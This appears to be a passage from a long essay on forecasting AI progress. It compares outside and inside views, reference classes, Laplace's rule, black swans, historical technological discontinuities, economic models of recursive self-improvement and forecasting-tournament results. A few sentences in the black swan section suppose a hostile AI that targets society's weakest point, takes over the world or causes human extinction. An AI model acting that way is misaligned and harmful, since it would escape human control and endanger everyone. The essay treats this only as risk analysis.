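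The weakness is the small number of cases. The table has two jumps in human economic growth, of about 250 and 60 times. If such jumps are random draws from a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the usual formula for predicting a third draw from two gives a 90% range from a twentyfold slowdown to a 300,000-fold speed-up, which is too wide to be much use. Adding the jump from brains to hunting narrows the range to between about 11 and 1,500 times, but the result then depends heavily on whether the size of animal brains belongs in the same series as the output of farms. Hanson himself says that it isn't directly comparable.

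The forecast also depends on which formula is fitted to the data, and the data barely distinguish between two that Hanson tried. He first added several exponential curves together, which matched the data with an average error of 1.8%. He then tried a formula that lets one kind of growth replace another either abruptly or gradually, and the error fell to 1.7%. If the next jump resembles an earlier one, the second model has the economy doubling every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In the first model, the doubling time could be anything from about 2.6 weeks to four years, which is about 160 times the second model's shortest forecast.

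A third possibility is that there are no separate eras. *Phase transitions and AGI* describes the economist Michael Kremer's model, which fits a single accelerating curve to the whole of history. Kremer tested it by checking whether isolated societies that started with more people also had faster technological growth, which is close to Henrich's idea about population and skill. In this account, growth stopped accelerating when population growth slowed, and AI could restart the acceleration by replacing human labour. Hanson reports that the best-fitting curve of this general kind had an average error of 10% and reached infinite output in 2004.

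The growth figures suggest that something might make the economy grow much faster. Hanson's argument that it would be AI is sensible, but it is an inside view because it relies on reasoning about causes. In the 2008 article he points out that farming, mining, transport and similar industries are each only a small part of a rich economy, so a breakthrough in one of them could not speed up the whole economy. Wages make up about two-thirds of all income, so a machine that could replace human workers might do so.

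### Reference class tennis

A blogger writing as taw soon used the outside view to make a very different forecast. Belief in a coming singularity, taw argued, belongs to the class of beliefs that a new world, good or evil, is about to arrive. By taw's count, none of these had ever come true, so readers should dismiss this one too. Commenters proposed other classes that gave the opposite answer, such as feats once declared impossible, including flying machines.

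Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, called this "reference class tennis". If he had to play, he would put self-improving AI in a class with the origin of life and the start of human design, both of which completely changed how new things come into existence. Judging by that class, anyone who expects things to go on much as before will look far too conservative. Whatever happens, he writes, somebody will be able to say afterwards that it resembled the origin of life, the invention of agriculture or a failed prophecy. He would rather reason about causes and make vague predictions.

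He also questioned what the psychological evidence supports. In one experiment, people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and people who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, on average. Japanese students expected to complete their essays ten days before the deadline but completed them one day before, which they said was usual for them. These people would have predicted better if they had relied only on when they finished last time. It doesn't follow that someone who has compared AI with farming should ignore how AI works.

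Hanson objected in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion, and had written at length about Yudkowsky's other arguments. He described the two views as ends of a continuum. An outside view uses easily observed features already known to be useful, while an inside view uses more hidden features and longer chains of inference. He suggested comparing the track records of the concepts on each side, including Yudkowsky's "intelligence" and "self-improving".

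Hanson seems right that a long chain of inferences deserves suspicion, but Yudkowsky also seems right that this suspicion doesn't identify the correct reference class. Their exchange about aliens shows how much freedom a forecaster has in choosing one. Hanson said the obvious outside view of contact with aliens comes from earlier contacts between societies. Yudkowsky asked why Hanson didn't extend the trend of contacts becoming more peaceful as technology improves, since he seemed to reason that way when he argued that AIs would trade with people.

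There is also some evidence that simple trends predict better than causal stories. In the discussion of *The Weak Inside View*, another 2008 essay by Yudkowsky, a commenter pointed out that people who planned around their own theories of faster or slower computing had failed, while those who followed the graph of Moore's law had succeeded. Yudkowsky admitted that he knew no systematic way to settle this disagreement. But trends can fail too, as when the clock speeds of computer chips stopped rising at their old rate in the mid-2000s because of power use and heat. Moore's law was also based on a long series of measurements of one thing, which is much better evidence than a handful of historical transitions.

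### One phrase for many methods

In 2021 Kokotajlo proposed that people stop saying "outside view". He had listed the things that people he knew called by that name. Only one, forecasting from a reference class, matched the term's original meaning. Others included extending a trend, averaging several models, deferring to experts, adjusting for a suspected bias, and feeling that the whole idea sounds like science fiction. One well-known model of when AI will arrive appeared both on this list and on his list of inside views.

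Kokotajlo worried mainly that these methods gain prestige from experiments that didn't test them. Studies in which past frequencies beat detailed planning don't justify rejecting an idea because it sounds strange. He also mocked the claim that forecasters must use an outside view because nobody has seen AGI take off. If anything, he wrote, we could use one much more effectively if we had seen lots of takeoffs.

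Yudkowsky responded that a forecaster is drawing an analogy, not taking an outside view, if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from each other. This test is better than the standard he set in 2005 because it allows for classes whose members vary a lot. It also helps Hanson's case, perhaps more than Yudkowsky intended, because the economies of foragers, farmers and factory owners have so little in common that one run by AIs might not stand out among them. But the test requires some way to measure difference, and people who disagree about AI also disagree about which differences matter.

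Another commenter thought Kokotajlo was exaggerating, since people usually make clear which kind of outside view they mean. The commenter suggested saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view". This seems worth doing because it reminds the reader that somebody chose the reference class.

### Counting failures since 1956

The underlying difficulty is much older than AI, and philosophers call it the *reference class problem*. The logician John Venn wrote in 1876 that everything has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. He considered the chance that John Smith, an Englishman of fifty with tuberculosis, would live to sixty-one. Englishmen of fifty and people with tuberculosis have different survival rates, and he belongs to both groups.

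It arises even when a forecaster uses nothing but the fact that AGI hasn't happened yet. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of something that has failed to happen every time so far. It is the rule that Yudkowsky used for biased coins in his reply to Chollet, applied to a coin that has only ever landed tails. It starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely. After *n* failures, the chance that the next trial also fails is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), and the chance that the one after that fails too is (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3). When we multiply these fractions together for *m* trials, nearly everything cancels:

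chance of no success in the next *m* trials = (*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

chance of at least one success = *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

AI researchers usually date their field from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If each year since then counts as a failed trial, *n* is 70, and the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10/81, or 12.3%. Each doubling of the computing power available to researchers could instead count as a trial. If there were 50 doublings so far and 20 in the next ten years, both invented figures, the chance would be 20/71, or 28.2%.

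| What counts as a trial | Failures so far | Trials in the next ten years | Chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month | 840 | 120 | 12.5% |
| A year | 70 | 10 | 12.3% |
| A doubling of computing power (invented figures) | 50 | 20 | 28.2% |

Switching from years to months hardly changes the estimate, because both spread the trials evenly over time, but counting doublings changes it a lot, because in this example they come almost three times as fast in the next decade as they did in the past. To choose between the 12% and the 28%, a forecaster has to decide whether AI progress depends more on time or on computing power, which is a question about causes that the rule doesn't address.

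The rule also gives absurd answers for the early years. In 1956, before any failures, it would have given a 50% chance of AGI within the first year, or 92% if each month counted as a trial.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tries to fix such problems in a report for Open Philanthropy. He replaces Laplace's rule with a family of rules in which the forecaster chooses four things. They are what counts as a trial, when to start counting, how likely the first trial was to succeed, and a number of "virtual successes" that controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. In the simplest version, with one virtual success and a first-trial probability of *f*, the formula becomes:

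chance of at least one success = *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1/*f* − 1)

If *f* is 1/2, this is Laplace's rule again. If *f* is 1/300, a value chosen here for illustration, the chance of AGI in the next ten years falls from 12.3% to 2.6%. Even after 70 years of failures, the estimate depends mostly on the chance of success the forecaster assumed for 1956.

Davidson's framework treats each calendar year as an attempt with the same unknown chance of success, as Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains. He chose his inputs using common sense and the history of other technologies. According to an online summary of his report, his central estimate was about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and other plausible choices gave estimates from 1% to 18%. He defines AGI as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost, which is a stricter standard than matching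 a typical person on most tasks.

A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* calls the result useless because no event in the history of AI was clearly the "first trial". The objection is fair about the mechanism, since AGI's arrival isn't decided by a random draw each year. But the estimate is still useful as an anchor of the sort Kahneman recommends. To get from 8% to 50%, a forecaster needs evidence that is about 11.5 times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2036 as if it won't. Recent progress may well provide such evidence, but the rule can't account for it, because it treats a year in which AI systems learned to write software the same as a year without any progress.

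Laplace's rule also shows that taw went too far. Even if a hundred prophecies of a new world had all failed, the rule would give the next one about a 1% chance of coming true. That is low, but it isn't a reason to ignore specific evidence.

### Where does AI belong?

The two sides disagree about which reference class AI belongs in, even before they consider any frequencies. Those who call AI network-constrained claim that it belongs with firms, economies and technologies, while those who call it potentially fully individual claim that it may not.

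A natural way to choose a reference class is to ask which features affect the outcome. When comparing house prices, we should consider the number of bathrooms, because houses with more of them tend to sell for more, but not the colour of the owner's eyes, which makes no difference. We can learn this from sales records because they cover houses that vary in both respects. But every agent on record has depended on others, so historical data can't show how much faster or slower a self-sufficient agent would grow.

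Combining classes, as a commenter on *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* suggests, doesn't help much with a self-sufficient AI either. We can look up fifty-year-old Englishmen with tuberculosis for John Smith because there were many of them in 1876, but there are no technologies that can also do everything a society does.

Forecasters therefore have to reason about causes to decide whether dependence matters. They might consider whether exact copying removes the need for teachers, how often an AI would need facts that only someone present could know, and whether it could build its own chip factories. These are inside-view questions, and someone who says that the outside view favours slow, networked progress has already answered them, perhaps without noticing.

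Outside views still have some use in either case. An AI that will eventually be self-sufficient would probably start out inside the human economy, where records of construction times, experiments and technology adoption still apply to it. Those records become less relevant as it takes over more of the work. If AI stays network-constrained, a forecaster still has to choose between reference classes as different as the spread of electricity and Hanson's transitions between eras.

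A forecaster who is unsure which kind of AI to expect can make an estimate for each case and weight the two by their probabilities. Suppose she is 80% confident that AI will be network-constrained. For that case, she uses past economies to estimate a 5% chance that world output will double within a single year by some date. If AI could be fully individual, she guesses 50%. Her overall estimate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50%, or 14%. Ten of those 14 percentage points come from the case she considers unlikely, for which she has no past frequencies.

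## Would a fully individual AI be a black swan?

Writers who doubt that history can guide forecasts about AI sometimes call AGI a black swan. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, made the term famous in his 2007 book *The Black Swan*. Europeans had only ever seen white swans and assumed there was no other kind, until they reached Australia and found black ones. In *On the Plumage of Birds*, the book's prologue, Taleb uses the name for events that meet three conditions:

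1. The event lies outside normal expectations, because nothing that happened before gave people good reason to think it possible.
2. It has an extreme impact.
3. People explain it afterwards in ways that make it look predictable.

### Whose surprise?

A fully individual AI would probably have an extreme impact, since it could do alone what now takes a society, though it might matter less if networks of AIs had already transformed the economy. It would also be easy to explain afterwards, because historians could cite AlphaGo Zero or Yudkowsky's argument about chimpanzees as evidence that it was foreseeable. But people find explanations for nearly everything, so this condition excludes very little.

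The surprise condition is harder to apply. Shmi, a commenter on *AGI as a Black Swan Event*, objects that people have predicted AGI for ages, though not its exact shape or timing. The same is true of self-sufficient AI, and Hanson was already arguing against something like it in 1999.

According to Taleb, whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the people who planned them, and he thinks his readers' worst mistake is to look for an "objective Black Swan". A fully individual AI would therefore be a black swan for an economist who forecasts only from past growth rates, but not for Kosoy. Taleb also counts the failure of a highly expected event to happen as a black swan, so if such an AI never arrived, that would be a black swan for someone who had planned their life around it.

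For most people who have thought about a fully individual AI, *grey swan* is a better term. Taleb's *Glossary* uses it for events such as earthquakes and stock market crashes, which we can partly take into account but can't calculate precisely. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) arranges risks on a scale from white through grey to black, and puts the COVID-19 pandemic nearer the white end because microbiology textbooks had warned of a pandemic 20 years earlier. A fully individual AI would be a much darker grey because, although people have described one in advance, no self-sufficient AI has ever existed, whereas there have been many pandemics.

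### What follows from the label

*AGI as a Black Swan Event* (Stephen McAleese, 2022) treats AGI as a black swan and concludes that its arrival and its effects on the world would be hard to predict. It adds that AGI's impact could be extreme and break with historical trends, and that past experience might be of little use in forecasting it.

He says that these claims hold only if AGI is a black swan, and that other models may fit it better. This caveat is fair, but it means we learn little from the label, because we would have to know whether AGI is hard to foresee before we could call it a black swan, and that is most of what he infers from the label.

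McAleese's historical examples give some independent support. Two years before the first powered flight, Wilbur Wright thought it was 50 years away. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" the day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. So even experts who are close to a breakthrough can fail to see it coming. But McAleese doesn't say how often experts have expected breakthroughs that never came. He also uses past cases as a guide to AI, which is somewhat at odds with his claim that such cases have little value.

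### Three claims under one name

Someone who calls AI a black swan may mean only that something can happen even though it never has. Taleb uses the term "round-trip fallacy" for the mistake of treating a lack of evidence for black swans as evidence that there are none. He illustrates the danger of relying on past experience with a turkey that becomes more confident of surviving with every day it lives, until someone kills it. By Laplace's rule, a turkey that had lived for 1,000 days would put its chance of dying the next day at 1 in 1,002, lower than ever before. It could have made a better estimate by considering why it was being fed. It's true that unprecedented things can happen, and this applies to a fully individual AI, but it shows only that we can't rule one out.

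Others mean that rare extremes can outweigh everything else. The tallest person in a town adds almost nothing to the total height of its inhabitants, but the richest may own more than all the others combined. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, explains what this means for forecasts. Suppose the chance of an event larger than *K* shrinks in proportion to *K* raised to the power −*α*, so that a smaller *α* makes extreme events more common. For large *K*, and *α* greater than 1, the events that exceed *K* have this average size:

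average size = *K* × *α* / (*α* − 1)

If *α* is 3, the average is 1.5 times *K*. If *α* is 1.15, a value from one of Taleb's illustrations, the average is about 7.7 times *K*. If *α* is 1 or less, the average is infinite. For something like height, the average gets proportionally closer to *K* as *K* grows. A forecaster could therefore be exactly right about the chance of a large event and still badly underestimate how much damage to expect.

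Neither of these points implies that nobody can forecast such events at all. A town that has had no earthquake for 200 years may still have one, and a single severe earthquake can do more damage than many smaller ones, but seismologists can still estimate how often severe earthquakes strike a region. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, say readers of *The Black Swan* often miss that some kinds of events have stable, well-known properties even though nobody can predict the individual cases. The Dutch, for example, design their dykes for the extremes their models lead them to expect, as well as for the worst floods on record.

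However, seismologists can extrapolate from thousands of smaller earthquakes, and nobody has a list of smaller self-sufficient AIs. The claim that forecasting is impossible is therefore closer to true here, at least for methods that rely on counting past cases.

### Should we predict or prepare?

Taleb recommends making ourselves robust to black swans instead of trying to predict them. McAleese replies in the comments on his essay that this won't work well for AGI. He would rather imagine a wide range of scenarios to turn "unknown unknowns" into "known unknowns".

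He doesn't explain there why resilience would fail, but plausible reasons exist. A bank can keep enough cash to survive a crash, but human extinction, which McAleese considers a possible result of AGI, would leave nobody to recover. A hostile AI, unlike an earthquake, might also target the weakest point. Taleb himself points out that knowing about a weakness can be useless if the enemy knows that you know.

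Lists of scenarios also have this problem, because a hostile AI could choose something that isn't on the list. McAleese's own essay also warns that adding detail makes a scenario less likely. "AGI takes over the world" can't be more probable than "someone creates AGI", and "AGI takes over the world and turns it into paperclips" is less probable still, however vivid it sounds. Imagining more scenarios helps us see what could happen, but it doesn't help us estimate how likely any of it is.

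The disagreement with Taleb is also smaller than it looks. For risks that spread and multiply, such as pandemics, Taleb and colleagues want evidence that something is harmless before accepting it. They also want people to act early, while doing so still requires little sacrifice, rather than wait for a catastrophe and then absorb it.

Tetlock and colleagues answer that this kind of precaution depends on unspoken judgments of probability. Without them, anyone with a frightening enough story could veto any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. Better forecasts also make it possible to catch the same share of real threats with fewer false alarms. In a hypothetical example based on forecasting tournament results, ordinary forecasters would have to accept false alarms in 67% of harmless cases to catch 84% of real threats, while the best forecasters would have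 to accept them in 50%.

But the tournament questions were about near-future events that experts thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Tetlock and colleagues admit that there are good statistical reasons to expect forecasting skill to fade as events get rarer, and that nobody knows how quickly. So their argument shows that we need probabilities for events like the arrival of a fully individual AI, but not that anyone can estimate them well.

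### How often does technology jump?

We may be able to count how often surprises happen even if nobody can predict a particular one. Hanson proposed counting predictions of unprecedented events. *Discontinuous progress investigation*, by the research group AI Impacts (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), instead counts *discontinuities*, jumps in a measured trend equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate.

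AI Impacts (2019) started from around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have improved abruptly, many of them from friends and from questions on Facebook and Quora. The researchers then looked for measurements and found 38 trends to study, such as the length of the longest bridge. For each new record, they calculated how many years ahead of the earlier trend it came. Suppose a trend had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600, and five years later it reached 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, so it counts as a 95-year discontinuity.

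They found 88 jumps of at least ten years and classed the 39 that were at least 100 years as large. Some of the older data were so sparse that a jump might have been noise, so they also judged which jumps clearly broke with the earlier trend. Ten events produced jumps that were both large and clear.

| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
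| The steamship Great Eastern | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Length of a bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
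| First intercontinental missile | Speed of delivering a weapon | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor | Highest working temperature | 140 |

A jump this large isn't necessarily a black swan. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship but ran at a loss for years. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words and worked for only about a month. Penicillin, by contrast, caused no jump in the syphilis figures the paper examined.

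Some large, unprecedented jumps may have been predictable. An unpowered missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, far faster than any aeroplane of the 1950s. Grace argues that anyone who had compared the trends could have seen that rockets would soon be fast enough, and that the speed record would then jump. But Grace was writing six decades later, and Taleb warns that black swans look predictable in hindsight.

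#### Correcting for the choice of trends

Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) had at least one large, clear jump. This share is probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose trends that people already suspected of jumping. It calls its result a loose upper bound. The study's only two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, had no jumps of even ten years' progress, but two trends are too few to tell us much.

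Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably weren't thinking about discontinuities. He judged, mostly from the Wikipedia articles, that 12 had a big discontinuity. He then assumed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives 4 in 50, or 8%. For AI, he guessed about 30%, and said he had no principled way to reach that number.

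A commenter on Sempere's post thinks the exercise is nearly useless because almost anything looks smooth with enough data, including the Industrial Revolution. The commenter asks whether progress in large ships seemed continuous to the Aztecs. This is Taleb's point about observers. A company that tests its AI every week might see steady improvement where everyone else sees a jump.

### Adding the unlikely case

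Grace reports that large, clear jumps occurred at an average rate of about 0.1% per trend per year, which gives a trend about a 1% chance of such a jump in ten years and a 5% chance in 50. But people who depended on others produced every trend in the study, so this rate is a reasonable starting point only for network-constrained AI.

The forecaster who gave fully individual AI a 20% chance can use the study for the other 80%, where AI is network-constrained. Suppose she gives a large jump a 5% chance in that case and guesses 50% if AI can be fully individual. She used the same figures to forecast world output, so the overall chance is again 14%, with 10 of those points coming from the fully individual case. All these numbers are invented, so it is worth changing them one at a time.

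| What she changes | Overall chance of a large jump |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 14% |
| Chance of a jump if AI is network-constrained: 1% instead of 5% | 10.8% |
| Chance that AI can be fully individual: 5% instead of 20% | 7.3% |
| Chance that AI can be fully individual: 40% instead of 20% | 23% |
| Chance of a jump if AI can be fully individual: 10% instead of 50% | 6% |

Even if better historical data cut the 5% to 1%, her forecast would stay above 10%. It depends much more on the 20% and the 50%, which she can estimate only from arguments about whether an AI could be self-sufficient and what it would do if it were. If a large jump did happen, she should raise her 20% to about 71%, because 10 of the 14 percentage points in her forecast came from the case where an AI is self-sufficient.

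She also can't infer the size of the jump from her 14%. The superconductor was 140 years ahead of its trend and nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead, yet both simply count as passing the 100-year threshold. Progress also might not return to its old pace after the jump. In 14 of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, at least one such change coincided with a jump, though Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

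The black swan objection is therefore a good reason to widen a forecast, as McAleese also advises for dates. A forecaster who expected AGI between 2032 and 2045 might widen the range to between 2028 and 2080. But the objection gives her no reason to favour 2028 over 2080, or a jump of 7,000 years over one of 140. Anyone who predicts a particular date or size has to argue for it from how AI works.

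## What does each view predict, and how have the predictions done?

Economists typically estimate how fast research will progress by treating it as a kind of production, with researchers as the input and new ideas as the output. If AI systems took over the work of improving AI, the speed-up would depend on how much output each extra researcher adds.

### A hundred times as many researchers

In many models of economic growth, research output is proportional to

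*N*^*p*

Here *N* is the number of researchers, and *p* is usually between 0 and 1. If *p* is 1, a hundred times as many researchers produce 100 times as much. If *p* is 0.5, they produce 10 times as much, and if *p* is 0.2, only 2.5 times.

*p* is low when researchers duplicate each other's work, spend their days coordinating or queue for the same equipment. Someone who thinks AI is network-constrained should expect a low *p* for AI researchers, at least until the supply of chips and experiments catches up with them. Someone who expects a fully individual AI can also accept a low *p*, because *N* is only the number of researchers, and one better mind might have ideas that no number of ordinary researchers would have.

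Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of this kind by the economist Charles Jones. It concerns algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which triples when developers need only a third of the computing to train a model of the same ability. The yearly improvement in *A* is proportional to

*N*^*p* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

A larger *β* means that improvements get harder to find more quickly as the easy ones run out. Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate, which is proportional to *N*^*p* / *A*^*β*. So the growth rate jumps when new researchers arrive, then falls as *A* rises. If *N* stays fixed after the jump and growth starts at rate *g*, efficiency after *t* years has multiplied by

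(1 + *βgt*)^(1/*β*)

The ratio *p*/*β* is the return to research. Growth stays steady only if *p* times the growth rate of research effort equals *β* times the growth rate of efficiency, so the ratio is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it at about 1, since both efficiency and research effort seem to have roughly tripled each year.

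The table applies that ratio to a hypothetical company whose efficiency was tripling every year. Its number of researchers suddenly increases a hundredfold, then stays constant. For simplicity, the table counts all research effort as researchers.

| *p* (and *β*) | Immediate speed-up | Efficiency gain in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 times | 111 times | 2.0 times | 1.5 times |
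| 0.5 | 10 times | 42 times | 3.4 times | 2.1 times |
| 0.2 | 2.5 times | 9 times | 4.6 times | 3.2 times |

Progress slows in every row. In the third year, the company with the highest *p* multiplies its efficiency by only 1.5, compared with 3 in a year before the new researchers arrived. It is still far ahead of where it would have been without them. A low *p* mostly spreads the gain over more years, provided the return to research stays the same. Someone who looked at only one year might see an explosion in the first or a plateau in the third.

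### Can the researchers improve themselves?

The table leaves out the loop that worries people most, in which better algorithms make better AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would produce a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour, computing or other outside inputs. Their condition, in simplified form, multiplies three quantities:

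return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The first quantity is about 1. The third is the gain in capability from multiplying efficiency by about 2.7. This gain seems to be 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests on one scale. The loop therefore sustains itself only if each extra point on the index adds at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort.

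The available evidence suggests that each point adds less than 15% to productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's own engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Even if they were right, a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% a point. At 15% a point, they would have become more than nine times as productive.

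The gap between 9% and 15% is less reassuring than it looks, because nobody knows exactly how fast algorithms are improving, and changing that rate alone moves the threshold a lot. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms for leading models improve by a factor of 2.5 to 10 a year, though some of these estimates cover only the first stage of training.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Extra research effort needed per index point |
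|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

At ten times a year, Anthropic's reported 9% a point would be enough. But the tenfold estimate is from 2026, and research effort has probably been growing faster lately, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. The fourfold productivity gain behind the 9% is also very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling over 16 points would be only about 4% a point, too little for any row of the table. So the loop probably isn't sustaining itself yet, but the calculation can't show how close it is.

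Each point on the index may also add more than the one before. In one version of the model, *K* copies of an AI with capability *C* do the work of *K* × *C*^*γ* standard researchers, and Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of *γ* between 0.15 and 0.3. At those values, a ten-point rise in the index has the same effect as multiplying the number of copies by between 4.5 and 20. How much this adds to research as a whole depends on the share of the research budget spent on running AIs. That share would have to be at least half to reach the 15% threshold.

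No company publishes its AI spending as a share of its research costs. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart in which OpenAI's daily AI spending for its median researcher rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Over 250 working days, $600 a day would come to $150,000. That is a large sum for one person's software, but we can't say whether it is a large share of OpenAI's research costs, because salaries and the computing for experiments are also expensive.

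The same formula also treats a better mind as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. Some research problems may be beyond any number of people, as linear algebra is beyond any number of chimpanzees in Yudkowsky's example. If so, the equivalence fails for those problems, and a model of this kind would underestimate a fully individual AI.

### Why the loop might stall

The model represents network limits as missing inputs. Suppose training a model has two stages that use equal amounts of computing, and AI researchers know how to improve only one of them. Even if they cut that stage's computing by a factor of a thousand, training as a whole becomes only about twice as efficient, as in Amdahl's law. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, an acceleration that ends when the unimproved stage uses nearly all the computing.

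Better algorithms may also be useless without more chips. In an extreme case from the paper, capability equals training compute, *T*, multiplied by either *T* or the quality of the algorithms, *A*, whichever is smaller. With *T* fixed at 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, and raising it further has no effect. Real algorithms surely don't depend on scale that much, although good evidence shows that past improvements have helped large models more than small ones. That may only be because companies with growing supplies of chips looked for algorithms that worked well at large scale.

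*Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a METR research note that shares two authors with the paper, discusses such bottlenecks. According to the note, the evidence for any of them is not overwhelming, and a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out. The note describes its calibration as very loose and a first draft.

### What a track record can test

If AI is network-constrained, its progress should follow the supply of chips, data and money, and slow down when that supply grows more slowly. A large gain in one part of the work should lead to a smaller gain in the finished product. If AI is becoming fully individual, progress should outpace the growth of those inputs, and each gain in capability should help research more than the last.

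Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short snippets out of chatbots to using agents that write and edit whole files. Cunningham and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's count, each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also found that its Claude Mythos Preview model made better decisions about AI research than people did 64% of the time, up from 50% for its 2025 models. Anthropic collected all of these figures itself and has an obvious interest in them.

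METR's outside assessment in October put AI development at Anthropic at very roughly twice its earlier pace, while engineers were producing eight times as much code and felt four times as productive. *p* would be 0.5 if the fourfold figure measured research effort, or a third if the eightfold figure did. These numbers are too crude to rely on, since they come from different months and lines of code are a poor measure of effort. But network limits would produce this pattern, in which gains shrink from code to perceived productivity to overall progress.

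A lone AI would face some of the same limits, since it too would have to wait for experiments. Every system in the record ran on chips and electricity that human firms supplied. The record can therefore show how quickly AI has improved inside the human economy and who predicted it, but not whether a self-sufficient agent is possible. AI could become self-sufficient after decades of slow improvement, or it could improve very fast and still always need suppliers.

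### Two outside views with different records

Two methods that Kokotajlo found people calling an "outside view" usually disagree about AI. A sceptic who relies on base rates expects predictions of dramatic change from AI to fail, as most such predictions do, or expects AI to spread slowly, as most technologies do. Someone who extends AI's own trends assumes that steady increases will continue.

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament for 169 people, including subject experts and *superforecasters*, people with proven records in forecasting. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 38 of the questions had answers by mid-2025, and four of these were about what AI systems could do. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each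 group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

A low probability isn't always a mistake, because a forecaster has to divide probability among many possible scores. But AI did better than expected in all four cases, and the superforecasters, who expected less of it than the experts did, were less accurate.

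The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Their median forecasts for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity were $3.50 a kilogram among experts and $4.50 among superforecasters, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. A sceptic who predicted hardly any change would have beaten them on carbon capture but badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. The tournament is therefore evidence only against scepticism about progress on AI tests over three years.

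Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still didn't clearly beat the trend rule. Many questions favored the simple rules because they concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no link between people's accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risks, so their scores are little help in deciding whom to believe about 2100.

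An earlier contest had a similar outcome. In mid-2021, the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict progress on the MATH benchmark. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they expected the best model to score 12.7% by June 2022, and many thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely. The actual score was far into the upper tail of their forecasts. In a follow-up contest for 2023, the best score was 69.6%, slightly below Steinhardt's own middle estimate. He knew the field and had seen the earlier forecasts fail, so his accuracy suggests that people can learn from such surprises.

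Sources disagree about which forecasters erred most. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that experts underestimated progress more than other forecasters did, while *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters on the site Hypermind missed by the widest margins. The results of the 2022 tournament fit the second account better.

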